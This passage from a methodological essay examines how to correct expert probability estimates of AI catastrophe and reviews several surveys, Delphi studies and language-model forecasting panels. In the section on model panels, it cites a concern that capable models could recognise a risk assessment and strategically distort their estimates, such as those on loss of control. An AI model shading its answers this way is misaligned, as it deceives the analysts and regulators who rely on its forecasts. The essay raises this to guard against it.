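Extremising usually means applying a slope above 1 to a group's average. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for doing this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that random error pulls the mean toward 50%. The median avoids this problem if errors are equally likely in either direction. Averaging the log-odds arguably avoids it too, as long as nobody answers 0% or 100%. The panel described earlier answered 1%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 30%. The mean of those answers is 9.6%, but averaging their log-odds gives 5.7%.

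The second reason also affects the median. Forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%, but they may not all be missing the same information. If five experts start at 50% and each moves to 60% because of a separate, independent piece of evidence, someone with all five pieces should be 88% confident. If the experts all moved because they read the same report, the combined probability should still be 60%.

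Baron and colleagues tested extremising on 80 two-option questions from the first year of a forecasting tournament with almost 2,000 participants, who rated their own expertise on each question. The scores below are average squared errors, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Group and average | Best slope | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
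| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The experts' forecasts needed less extremising, as expected if the experts had more of the relevant information, and medians needed less than means. The improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the slopes using the same questions and left out one on which the average forecast had been on the wrong side of 50%. In later work they found cases where the best slope was below 1.

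These slopes would greatly change estimates of rare catastrophes. A slope of 2.43 turns 5% into 0.08%, a more than sixtyfold reduction. There is also less reason to apply such a correction after a Delphi discussion, because the experts have already shared much of what they know.

Extremising away from 50% can move the average in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that the analyst should move it away from the marginal mean, which is the probability before anyone has specific information. Suppose this probability is 1%, and two experts with independent evidence each raise it to 5%. Combining their evidence gives 22%, but applying a slope of 2 around 50% to their 5% average gives 0.3%. For AI catastrophe, experts disagree about the starting probability, so the analyst may not know whether extremising should raise or lower the average.

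### Making answers coherent

Coherence-based adjustment replaces a set of contradictory answers with the closest set that follows the rules of probability. Mandel and Barnes cite earlier work by Karvetski, Olson and others in which the adjustment improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't.

The expert reported 9.5% for a catastrophe but 6.8% and 7.7% for its two parts, which add up to 14.5%, five points more than the whole. The smallest adjustment that makes the answers consistent, measured by the sum of squared changes, divides those five points equally among the three answers. It lowers the parts to 5.1% and 6.0% and raises the whole to 11.2%. This is reasonable if her answers contain independent errors of similar size. But she believes the whole is 5%, and her answers are inconsistent because she hedged toward 50%, so the adjustment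 moves her answer for the whole further from her belief. Interior additivity recovered the 5% from the same three numbers. The analyst therefore needs to know why the answers are inconsistent before choosing a correction.

Coherence weighting leaves the answers unchanged but gives more weight to experts whose own answers contradict one another less. This may help if contradictions are a sign of carelessness. But an expert can also be coherent because she calculated some answers from others. Unlike Cooke's weights, coherence weights don't require questions with known answers, but they are weaker evidence that an expert is accurate.

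### When experts are too confident

The main objection to making answers more extreme is that experts are often overconfident already. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement. The slope of 2.2 from the Canadian study would raise their 90% to 99.2%, and lowering it to the observed 58% would take a slope of about 0.15.

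The Canadian analysts wrote official reports, consulted colleagues and had to defend their conclusions to managers, whereas Friedman's officials answered survey questions intuitively. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, so the Canadian result wasn't limited to one set of forecasts. An AI panel could resemble either group, depending on how much time it has and how much concern about blame affects its answers.

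Overconfidence may also grow the further ahead people forecast, and AI experts often forecast decades ahead. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained 55% two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

Individual forecasters can be overconfident even when the average of their forecasts is underconfident. Friedman reports that participants in the Good Judgment Project, which produced Baron and colleagues' data, assigned a probability of 95% to events that happened closer to 85% of the time. Extremising still improved their averages. The tournament results are therefore no reason to extremise individual experts' answers or the separate rows of a probability table.

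Without outcomes, the analyst must take a slope from other questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that this gives the analyst too much freedom, and cites a study of geopolitical forecasts in which the best slopes ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. Across that range, an average of 5% could become anything from 3.2% to about 1 in 100,000. Near-term questions about AI would be a better source, though they have the limits described in the previous section.

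Telling all experts to be more or less confident has the same weakness as borrowing a slope. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that general warnings against overconfidence may produce underconfidence, because the right remedy depends on the direction and size of the existing bias.

### Asking again

If the experts are still available, asking them a second question is usually better than applying a formula. It doesn't assume that every expert has the same pull weight, and it can reveal that an expert misread the question. The analyst could tell the expert who answered 77%, 9.5% and 5.9% that her figures imply about 87 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, then ask whether that matches her view and, if not, which answer she would change. The analyst shouldn't show her a corrected figure of 4.2%, because it would act as an anchor.

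Baron and colleagues suggest another approach, asking the expert whether the event will happen, how likely she is to be right, and how likely she would be to be right if she had all the available information. The last answer may show how much she has moderated her estimate because of missing information, although it is hard to judge what one doesn't know.

Brief training can also help. In an experiment in Friedman's study, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. But an anchored or cautious expert may give the same answer when asked again. Formulas are more useful for old data, and for group averages, since no single expert can report the whole panel's combined evidence.

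### Reporting raw and corrected values

The raw result should remain the main one unless the analyst estimated the correction on the same panel, using similar questions. She should print any corrected result beside it, with the formula, the source of the parameter and a plausible range. For the expert above, that might look like this:

| Version | Source of the parameter | Probability of catastrophe |
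|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | None | 8.7% |
| Pull weight of 0.05 on each answer | Low estimate from this panel | 6.6% |
| Pull weight of 0.1 on each answer | Best estimate from this panel | 4.2% |
| Slope of 2.43 on the result | Forecasting tournament | 0.3% |

The pull weight can't be above about 0.12, because correcting the answer of 5.9% would then give a negative probability. At that limit, the probability of catastrophe would be 3.3%. The last row shows how much a borrowed slope can change the result, and the analyst shouldn't base a decision on that row.

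If a regulator's limit were 5%, the raw result would be above it and the best corrected estimate below it, so the analyst should state that the decision depends on the correction. She should also clearly label the figure as corrected. Mandel and Barnes warn that readers used to cautious forecasts may already adjust for the caution, and would then correct the same bias twice.

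## Reading the published probabilities of AI catastrophe

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe range from less than 0.1% to about 50%. Much of that range comes from asking different people about different events, so it helps to check the question before suspecting bias. Most of the panels described their forms in enough detail to show which biases could have affected the answers, but few tested whether any did.

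### 272 experts and five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, run from September to November 2025. The 272 experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert distributed 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

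"Catastrophic" covered ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses or a global loss of privacy. Under current practices, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With cost-effective mitigation, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has the headline that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability. The paper itself describes its figures more carefully, as summaries of what experts believe.

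An even split across the form's five levels would give "catastrophic" 20%. An expert who thought catastrophe impossible, but gave the even split a weight of 0.25 in her answer, would report 5%. A pull weight of that size could therefore produce the panel's lowest figures by itself. No one has measured the pull weight for this panel, and doing so would require a second form with a different number of levels.

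Some evidence counts against a pull that strong. The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, compared with 12.8% for false information, and a common pull toward 20% could shrink that difference but not create it. Experts also lowered their ratings for every risk when they assumed mitigation, although they could see which answer ought to be lower. Some written comments are hard to reconcile with an even split. One expert put 70% on substantial harm from discrimination and 30% on severe harm, which left nothing for catastrophe.

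Disagreement among the experts could have produced the same averages. If 80 experts out of 100 say 2% and the other 20 say 60%, the mean is 13.6%, though nobody gave an answer near that. The researchers found that experts differed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so the panel's means shouldn't be read as typical answers.

The table shows what the experts would have believed if they had all been pulled toward 20% with the same weight.

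| Risk and scenario | Reported | Held if α = 0.1 | Held if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, current practices | 21.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| False information, current practices | 12.8% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities, with mitigation | 12% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Power centralisation, with mitigation | 11% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| A risk reported at 5% | 5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Correcting for a pull toward the default hardly changes the highest figures, because they are already close to it. The five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation are more sensitive to the correction, because the panel gave them only 11% or 12%. Correction lowers a reported probability r to a threshold t when the pull weight is (r − t)/(d − t), where d is the default (20%). For a threshold of 10%, that weight is 0.1 for a reported 11% and 0.2 for a reported 12%.

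#### Other weak points in the form

The names of the risks may have raised some of the panel's probabilities. One risk on the form was called "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", and the name of another, which covered weapons and cyberattacks, included "mass harm". These two received the highest probabilities of catastrophe among the five risks rated most severe. They may well be the most dangerous, but testing whether the names contributed would require giving part of the panel neutral names.

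The scale also had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but the "severe" level still ended at $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up to a catastrophe or down to the "severe" level.

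Experts didn't always judge the same event. One asked whether to count all the harm from a biased AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Another thought lack of transparency did little damage in itself, because its consequences belonged under other risks. The form was most clearly unsuited to rating the welfare of AI systems. None of its ten kinds of harm applied to them, so experts were instructed to adapt the human rights column. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, and the researchers left AI welfare out of the main figures.

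In later rounds, experts saw their colleagues' comments, some of which contained numbers, and histograms of the group's answers. The form also filled in each expert's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Both features could have caused anchoring. The researchers tried to avoid anchoring when they described mitigation by leaving out figures such as a share of GDP, and accepted that different experts would imagine different policies.

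### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. In its best-known question, respondents estimate how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power. They can type any number, and the question doesn't specify a date by which the outcome would have to occur.

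The group collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier, but opinion shifted less than the doubling suggests. People favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. In the latest round, that share was 51% across the three versions of the question.

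With a margin that small, a few meaningless answers could change the median. Suppose 3% of respondents wrote "50" because they didn't know. Without them, 48 of every 97 respondents would have answered 10% or more, which is just under half, so the median would fall below 10%. The mean would drop by only about one percentage point. Anyone comparing survey rounds should look at the whole distribution.

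The answers also limit how strong a uniform pull toward 50% could have been. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. Under the pull-weight formula, an answer of 1% is impossible if α is above 0.02. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore felt almost no pull toward 50%, though the others could have felt a much stronger one.

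#### A narrower event with a higher probability

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked different groups of respondents different versions of the question in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
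| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, but its median and mean estimates were higher. If the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for such a lopsided distribution, the standard error of the difference between the means would be about 1.2 points, and the observed difference of 3.2 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Support theory predicts an error like this, because naming a cause brings to mind reasons that the general question doesn't.

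Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. The difference of about three percentage points between the versions gives this criticism some support, but it doesn't suggest that respondents would have put the risk near zero if AI Impacts had asked more neutrally.

#### Five outcomes or one

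Another question in the survey asked respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of "extremely bad". The default answer, an even split, was therefore 20% for "extremely bad", compared with 50% for the direct questions. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The lowest share came from the five-outcome question.

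Partition dependence would produce a difference in that direction, but the questions differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it. The five-outcome version is conditional on highly capable AI existing, which should raise the probability of disaster. It is also about the overall effect, so a respondent might rate permanent disempowerment in a comfortable world as merely "bad", although that outcome would count in full under the direct question.

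In these surveys, wording most clearly affects the dates respondents give. In the latest round, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 round, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. The respondents were AI researchers, so wording can affect even experts' answers about their own field.

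#### Who answered

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. If the people who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6%, not 18%. The 5% is arbitrary, and the missing answers could also be higher. The survey team thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where it finds names. According to the review of forecasting methods, such surveys may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

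Grace and colleagues tried to reduce self-selection bias in their 2023 survey by revealing little about its content before people agreed to take part. That should keep researchers who are worried about AI from being overrepresented, but it can't show what those who didn't take part think.

### An audience at Harvard

People who attended a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The AI researchers' median in 2023 was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

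A mean this close to 50% may reflect hedging, with everyone in the audience choosing the middle range because they had no idea. But the audience might also have spread evenly over the ranges, or half might have been nearly certain of disaster and half nearly certain of safety. An "I don't know" option would have helped distinguish the first case from the other two.

The form asked people to choose a range instead of writing a number, which could have raised low answers. If it used five equal ranges, for example, someone who believed the probability was 0.1% would be counted as 10%, the midpoint of the lowest range. But this rounding can't explain the difference in medians, since most AI researchers would also have chosen the lowest range. The ranges could explain it only if seeing them changed what people believed or were willing to say.

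The Harvard researchers list other likely reasons. The audience had chosen to attend and was a different population from AI researchers, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. The researchers had also added a phrase in brackets about "unimpeded" AI, which may have led people to assume that nobody would intervene. Because all of these changed along with the ranges, the survey can't show how much the ranges mattered, and it is best treated as a description of one audience.

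### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 round. The panel gave the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

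| AI causes a catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Because these figures are the experts' medians, at least half of the experts answered 0.08% or less for the slow scenario in 2030. An expert whose answers were pulled toward 50% with a weight above 0.0016 could not have answered that low. This is the best evidence from any of these surveys that AI experts don't all hedge toward 50%, although experts who answered this low for 2030 might still hedge about 2100.

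The institute says that rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Hedging toward 50% would shrink these ratios. The answers for 2050 were 1% and 5%. If a default of 50% had made up a tenth of each answer, neither could have been below 5%, so nobody could have answered 1%. Even if the default had a weight of 0.01, the underlying beliefs would be about 0.5% and 4.5%, a ratio of nine.

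A bias in the other direction is also possible. Experts who see the "slow" and "rapid" scenarios together may exaggerate the difference between them because they know the institute is interested in it. Giving each scenario to a separate half of the panel would test this. The description of rapid progress could also make disaster easier to picture, much as naming a cause does.

The answers pass a check for coherence, though a rough one, since medians needn't add up. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves 5% for other causes. In the slow scenario, experts attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of about 6.7% and leaves 4.7% for other causes. The non-AI risk is nearly the same in both scenarios, as one would expect if the experts had distinguished between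 the two kinds of risk.

Calculating a single probability for 2100 also requires the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's introduction to the panel, gives averages of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for the middle scenario. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall probability is between about 4% and 8%. These weights are doubtful, because a commenter argued that the institute had misreported what experts were asked about the scenarios.

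The published probabilities may also be out of date. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. A panel that underestimates progress will give too little weight to fast progress, the scenario in which it considers catastrophe more likely. This error can occur without hedging toward 50%, and correcting for hedging would make it worse.

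#### Conditional trees

In 2024 the institute published a study of "conditional trees", simplified Bayesian networks that show which earlier events would change an expert's view of AI risk. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three skilled generalist forecasters, and drew up 75 questions that would resolve before 2030. They then asked people how much the answers to some of these questions, and to existing forecasting questions about AI, would change their estimate of the risk. People expected larger changes from the new questions.

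Hedging brings conditional answers closer together, so it would make a question of this kind look less useful than it is. With a pull weight of 0.1, an expert who believes that a warning sign raises the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 20% would report a rise from 6.8% to 23%. If hedging is equally strong for all the questions, it may not change their ranking. The study also relied on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and they may react differently when the events occur.

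### What could explain the spread

The main results are easier to compare when the events stand beside them.

| Panel | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same, by 2030 | 1% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same, by 2100 | 10% (median) |
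| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Harvard audience | Similar to AI Impacts | 40–60% (median) |

The Delphi study's 21.5% and the institute's 1% both concern 2030, but they don't contradict each other, because the Delphi figure is for a million deaths, about 0.01% of the world's population, and the institute's is for a larger catastrophe.

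In a question closer to the Delphi panel's, the institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert answered 62%, and gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel put the probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21% by 2030, even though its definition required a million deaths rather than 50.

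The Delphi study's list of alternatives can't account for this difference, because a pull toward 20% has almost no effect on an answer of 21%. More likely explanations are that the study reported means, counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, and let experts choose the risks they rated. The study acknowledges that people who volunteer to assess AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and may worry most about their own specialty. But specialists don't always rate their own subject higher than outsiders do. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts chose three main concerns from the full list, but only twentieth in the severity ratings by specialists.

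Selection effects can also arise between professions. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament had the same questions and background material, but the experts' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times as high. In the institute's recent panel, however, superforecasters gave the smaller AI-driven event a probability of 70%, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to every kind of harm from AI.

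#### Real disagreement or different amounts of hedging

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey saw much the same question, and the middle half of them still gave answers from 1% to 25%. If they had all hedged by the same amount, their beliefs would differ even more than their answers. But people may hedge by different amounts. For example, three people who all believe 1% would report about 1%, 10% and 25%, the quartiles of the survey, if they gave a default of 50% weights of 0, 0.18 and 0.49. Enke and Graeber found weights of about 0.5 among their less certain participants, so the survey answers alone can't rule out this explanation.

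The reasons people give show that they disagree about AI itself, which makes it much less plausible that their probabilities differ only because they use the scale differently. One expert in the Delphi study extrapolated from the length of software tasks that AI can complete and concluded that an undetected misaligned system could attack critical infrastructure by 2030. Another said that AI tools advanced enough to form their own goals didn't exist yet.

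Answers above 50% are also hard to attribute to hedging toward the middle. In a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, three mathematics professors put the probability of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others called the risk low, while a third group said too little was known to estimate it. On a form that requires a number, members of that last group might have written "50" or left the survey, and either would distort the average.

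Differences between the events, the people and their opinions of AI can account for most of the spread. In the available measurements, wording changed experts' mean probability of catastrophe by a few percentage points. The effect could be larger, because no panel of AI experts has taken the test in which the public's median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. If a format changed experts' answers by even a hundredth of that factor, it would matter more than anything else in the table.

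### The dispute over using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable past cases nor an accepted theory, so their numbers rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at judging very rare events. For example, a forecaster who gives 1% to events with a true probability of one in a million adds only about 0.0001 to their average squared error on those events, too little for any realistic test to detect.

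They add that governments need to justify restrictions to people who don't share the forecasters' beliefs. Better calibration wouldn't fully answer this objection, since a citizen may reasonably ask for evidence she can examine herself, and the forecasters' written reasons help with that more than an average corrected for bias does.

People who reject these probabilities can still support action on AI risk. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" but still wanted governments to regulate AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Lohn (2026) proposes tools that need no probability at all. An analyst could, for instance, compare policies across several scenarios and choose one that avoids the worst outcomes in each.

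Others think decisions can't wait for better estimates. The Delphi study called for urgent action based on its results. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, because both are far too high. This argument is strong if the bias is moderate. Whether it also answers Narayanan and Kapoor depends on how wrong the estimates could be.

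#### When a correction would change the decision

Suppose a policy costs C and would prevent a fraction s of catastrophes, each causing a loss L. Considering only the average costs and benefits, the policy is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above

C / (s × L)

A policy that costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. An analyst who corrects a reported 12% to 9.3% would still recommend the policy, and would also recommend it at 2% or 17%. If the policy instead costs $500 billion, the threshold is 10% and the correction reverses the recommendation.

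The same applies to a regulator who uses a fixed limit. The Delphi team says that many risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. Correcting for a pull weight of 0.2 would bring all five risks that remained above 10% after mitigation down to that limit or below. But frameworks for other hazards are often much stricter. Under the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams, which the team cites, the case for action grows once the annual probability of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000, or about 0.05% over five years. The pull weight would have to be 0.6 to bring a reported 12% down to that level. If the pull was equally strong for every risk, a weight of 0.6 is ruled out, because no answer could then be below 12% (60% of the 20% default), and some of the panel's answers were.

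This reassurance would fail if a change of format could move experts' answers nearly as far as it moved the public's in the tournament's wording experiment. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million is below every threshold mentioned here, and a regulator could not rely on expert numbers that unstable even for cheap policies. She would have to justify the policy by the evidence about what AI systems can do and how well safeguards work. Asking experts for both percentages and odds would therefore be more useful to her than a precise estimate of α.

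A regulator also needs to know what the forecasters assumed about regulation. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that people may give a low probability of disaster because they expect governments to prevent it. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel reasoned this way, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Using their low figures as an argument against such rules would be a mistake.

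The Delphi study's two scenarios come closer to what a regulator needs because they cover the risk with and without further mitigation. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's averages imply that mitigation cuts the probability of catastrophe by 44%, from 21.5% to 12%. If a quarter of each answer came from the default, the experts' beliefs would imply a cut of 58%, from 22% to 9.3%. Correcting for the pull toward the default would then make the risk after mitigation look smaller and the case for mitigation stronger.

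## Using language models as the panel

An analyst can also put questions to language models, which are much more readily available than human experts. *Scalable Delphi* notes that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that useful estimates require deep knowledge of both AI and the field it might harm, and few people have both. A panel of human experts also can't fill a network with hundreds of entries. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates, far more than its nine human experts could provide. Language models don't tire, and an analyst can ask one the same question in twenty wordings, starting a new session each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

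### How a simulated panel works

*Scalable Delphi* uses language models as both the experts and the facilitator in the Delphi method. The analyst gives five copies of a model the same evidence she would give human experts. Each copy has a different persona, such as a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory or a compliance officer. A separate copy writes the anonymous summary between rounds. The analyst then takes the mean of the final estimates, or the median if they are skewed.

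Changing the persona adds less variety to the panel than changing the model. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, different personas on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round, while the same persona on two different models was 4.8 points apart. After the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only shrank to 4.4. Five personas on the same model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. Close agreement in the final round is a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is, so an analyst should look instead at the first-round spread and the differences between models.

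### Tests with known answers

The researchers tested the method on three sets of hacking tasks for which other groups had published the success rates of AI agents. They hid one agent's result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points. Guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points. The panels were well calibrated, with predicted and observed rates 1.6 to 4.1 points apart on average.

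When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation on one set fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels were evidently using knowledge about the agents rather than just patterns in the numbers. Memory of the published results can't easily explain the panels' success, because two of the three sets came out after the models' training data ended.

The ranges were much less reliable than the estimates, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. The test was easier than a question about catastrophe because the panel saw results for many similar agents, and no comparable data are available for AI catastrophes. The test also used a single round, so it doesn't show whether the summary and revision improve accuracy.

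### Comparisons with human experts

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared the human panel's answers on ransomware with those Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave under five personas. The study used one round of estimates because a second had made little difference in trials. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

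Multiplying the quantities together widens those gaps. If the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack were each 55% too low, the product would be 91% too low. In SaferAI's full calculation, the human answers could imply an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated answers do.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and their estimates rose less consistently with task difficulty. Some estimated a smaller effect for AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. SaferAI suggests that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack, or that the difficulty ranking was wrong.

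#### Why agreement doesn't rule out bias

If experts believe a probability is 5% but report 9.5% because they hedge, a model trained on what such experts write could also answer 9.5%. The model panel's answer would then match the expert panel's, but both would be nearly twice what the experts believe.

A shared briefing can have the same effect. In *Scalable Delphi*, simulated and human panels agreed most closely when the answer was near a known baseline, as they would if both were anchored to it. This doesn't prove anchoring, because the baseline is also useful information. But an analyst can test for it by rerunning the simulated panel without the baseline, or with a false one, which takes almost no effort.

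Human panels also disagree with each other. In an earlier study of malware, two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the panel with the higher estimates, but this doesn't show that the panel was right.

Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because the models estimating the risk are the same kind of system as the ones that pose it. More capable models may recognise that they are being used to assess AI risk and change their answers strategically. Checking that a model agrees with past human panels would do little to guard against this, since it could match their estimates for ransomware and still distort its estimates for loss of control.

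### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of model forecasts, on September 11. AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Two are from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the four forecasts are unlikely to be independent of one another. The table compares the models' first forecasts with those of the institute's human experts, who answered a similar question in May and June. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

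| Deadline | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

The four models' probabilities of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute argues that the models can be trusted because one matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve soon, but it can't show whether 6% is a better estimate than 2% for a catastrophe by 2050.

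The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) updates its forecasts every week, and each model chooses its own web searches and sources. Searching keeps the forecasts current, but it also lets a model find published probabilities of catastrophe, including the institute's own, before it answers. Asking each model for a first estimate without web access would show how much the search changes its estimate.

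The figures pass two simple coherence checks, since the risk rises with each later deadline and the risk from AI never exceeds the risk from all causes. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves 2.5% for other causes by 2050. A few weeks later, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave the AI risk as less than 5% and the total as still 8.5%, which leaves more than 3.5% for other causes. It is hard to see why the risk from pandemics and nuclear war would have risen just as the risk from AI fell. But these figures are medians, which needn't add up, so checking for a contradiction requires each model's own answers.

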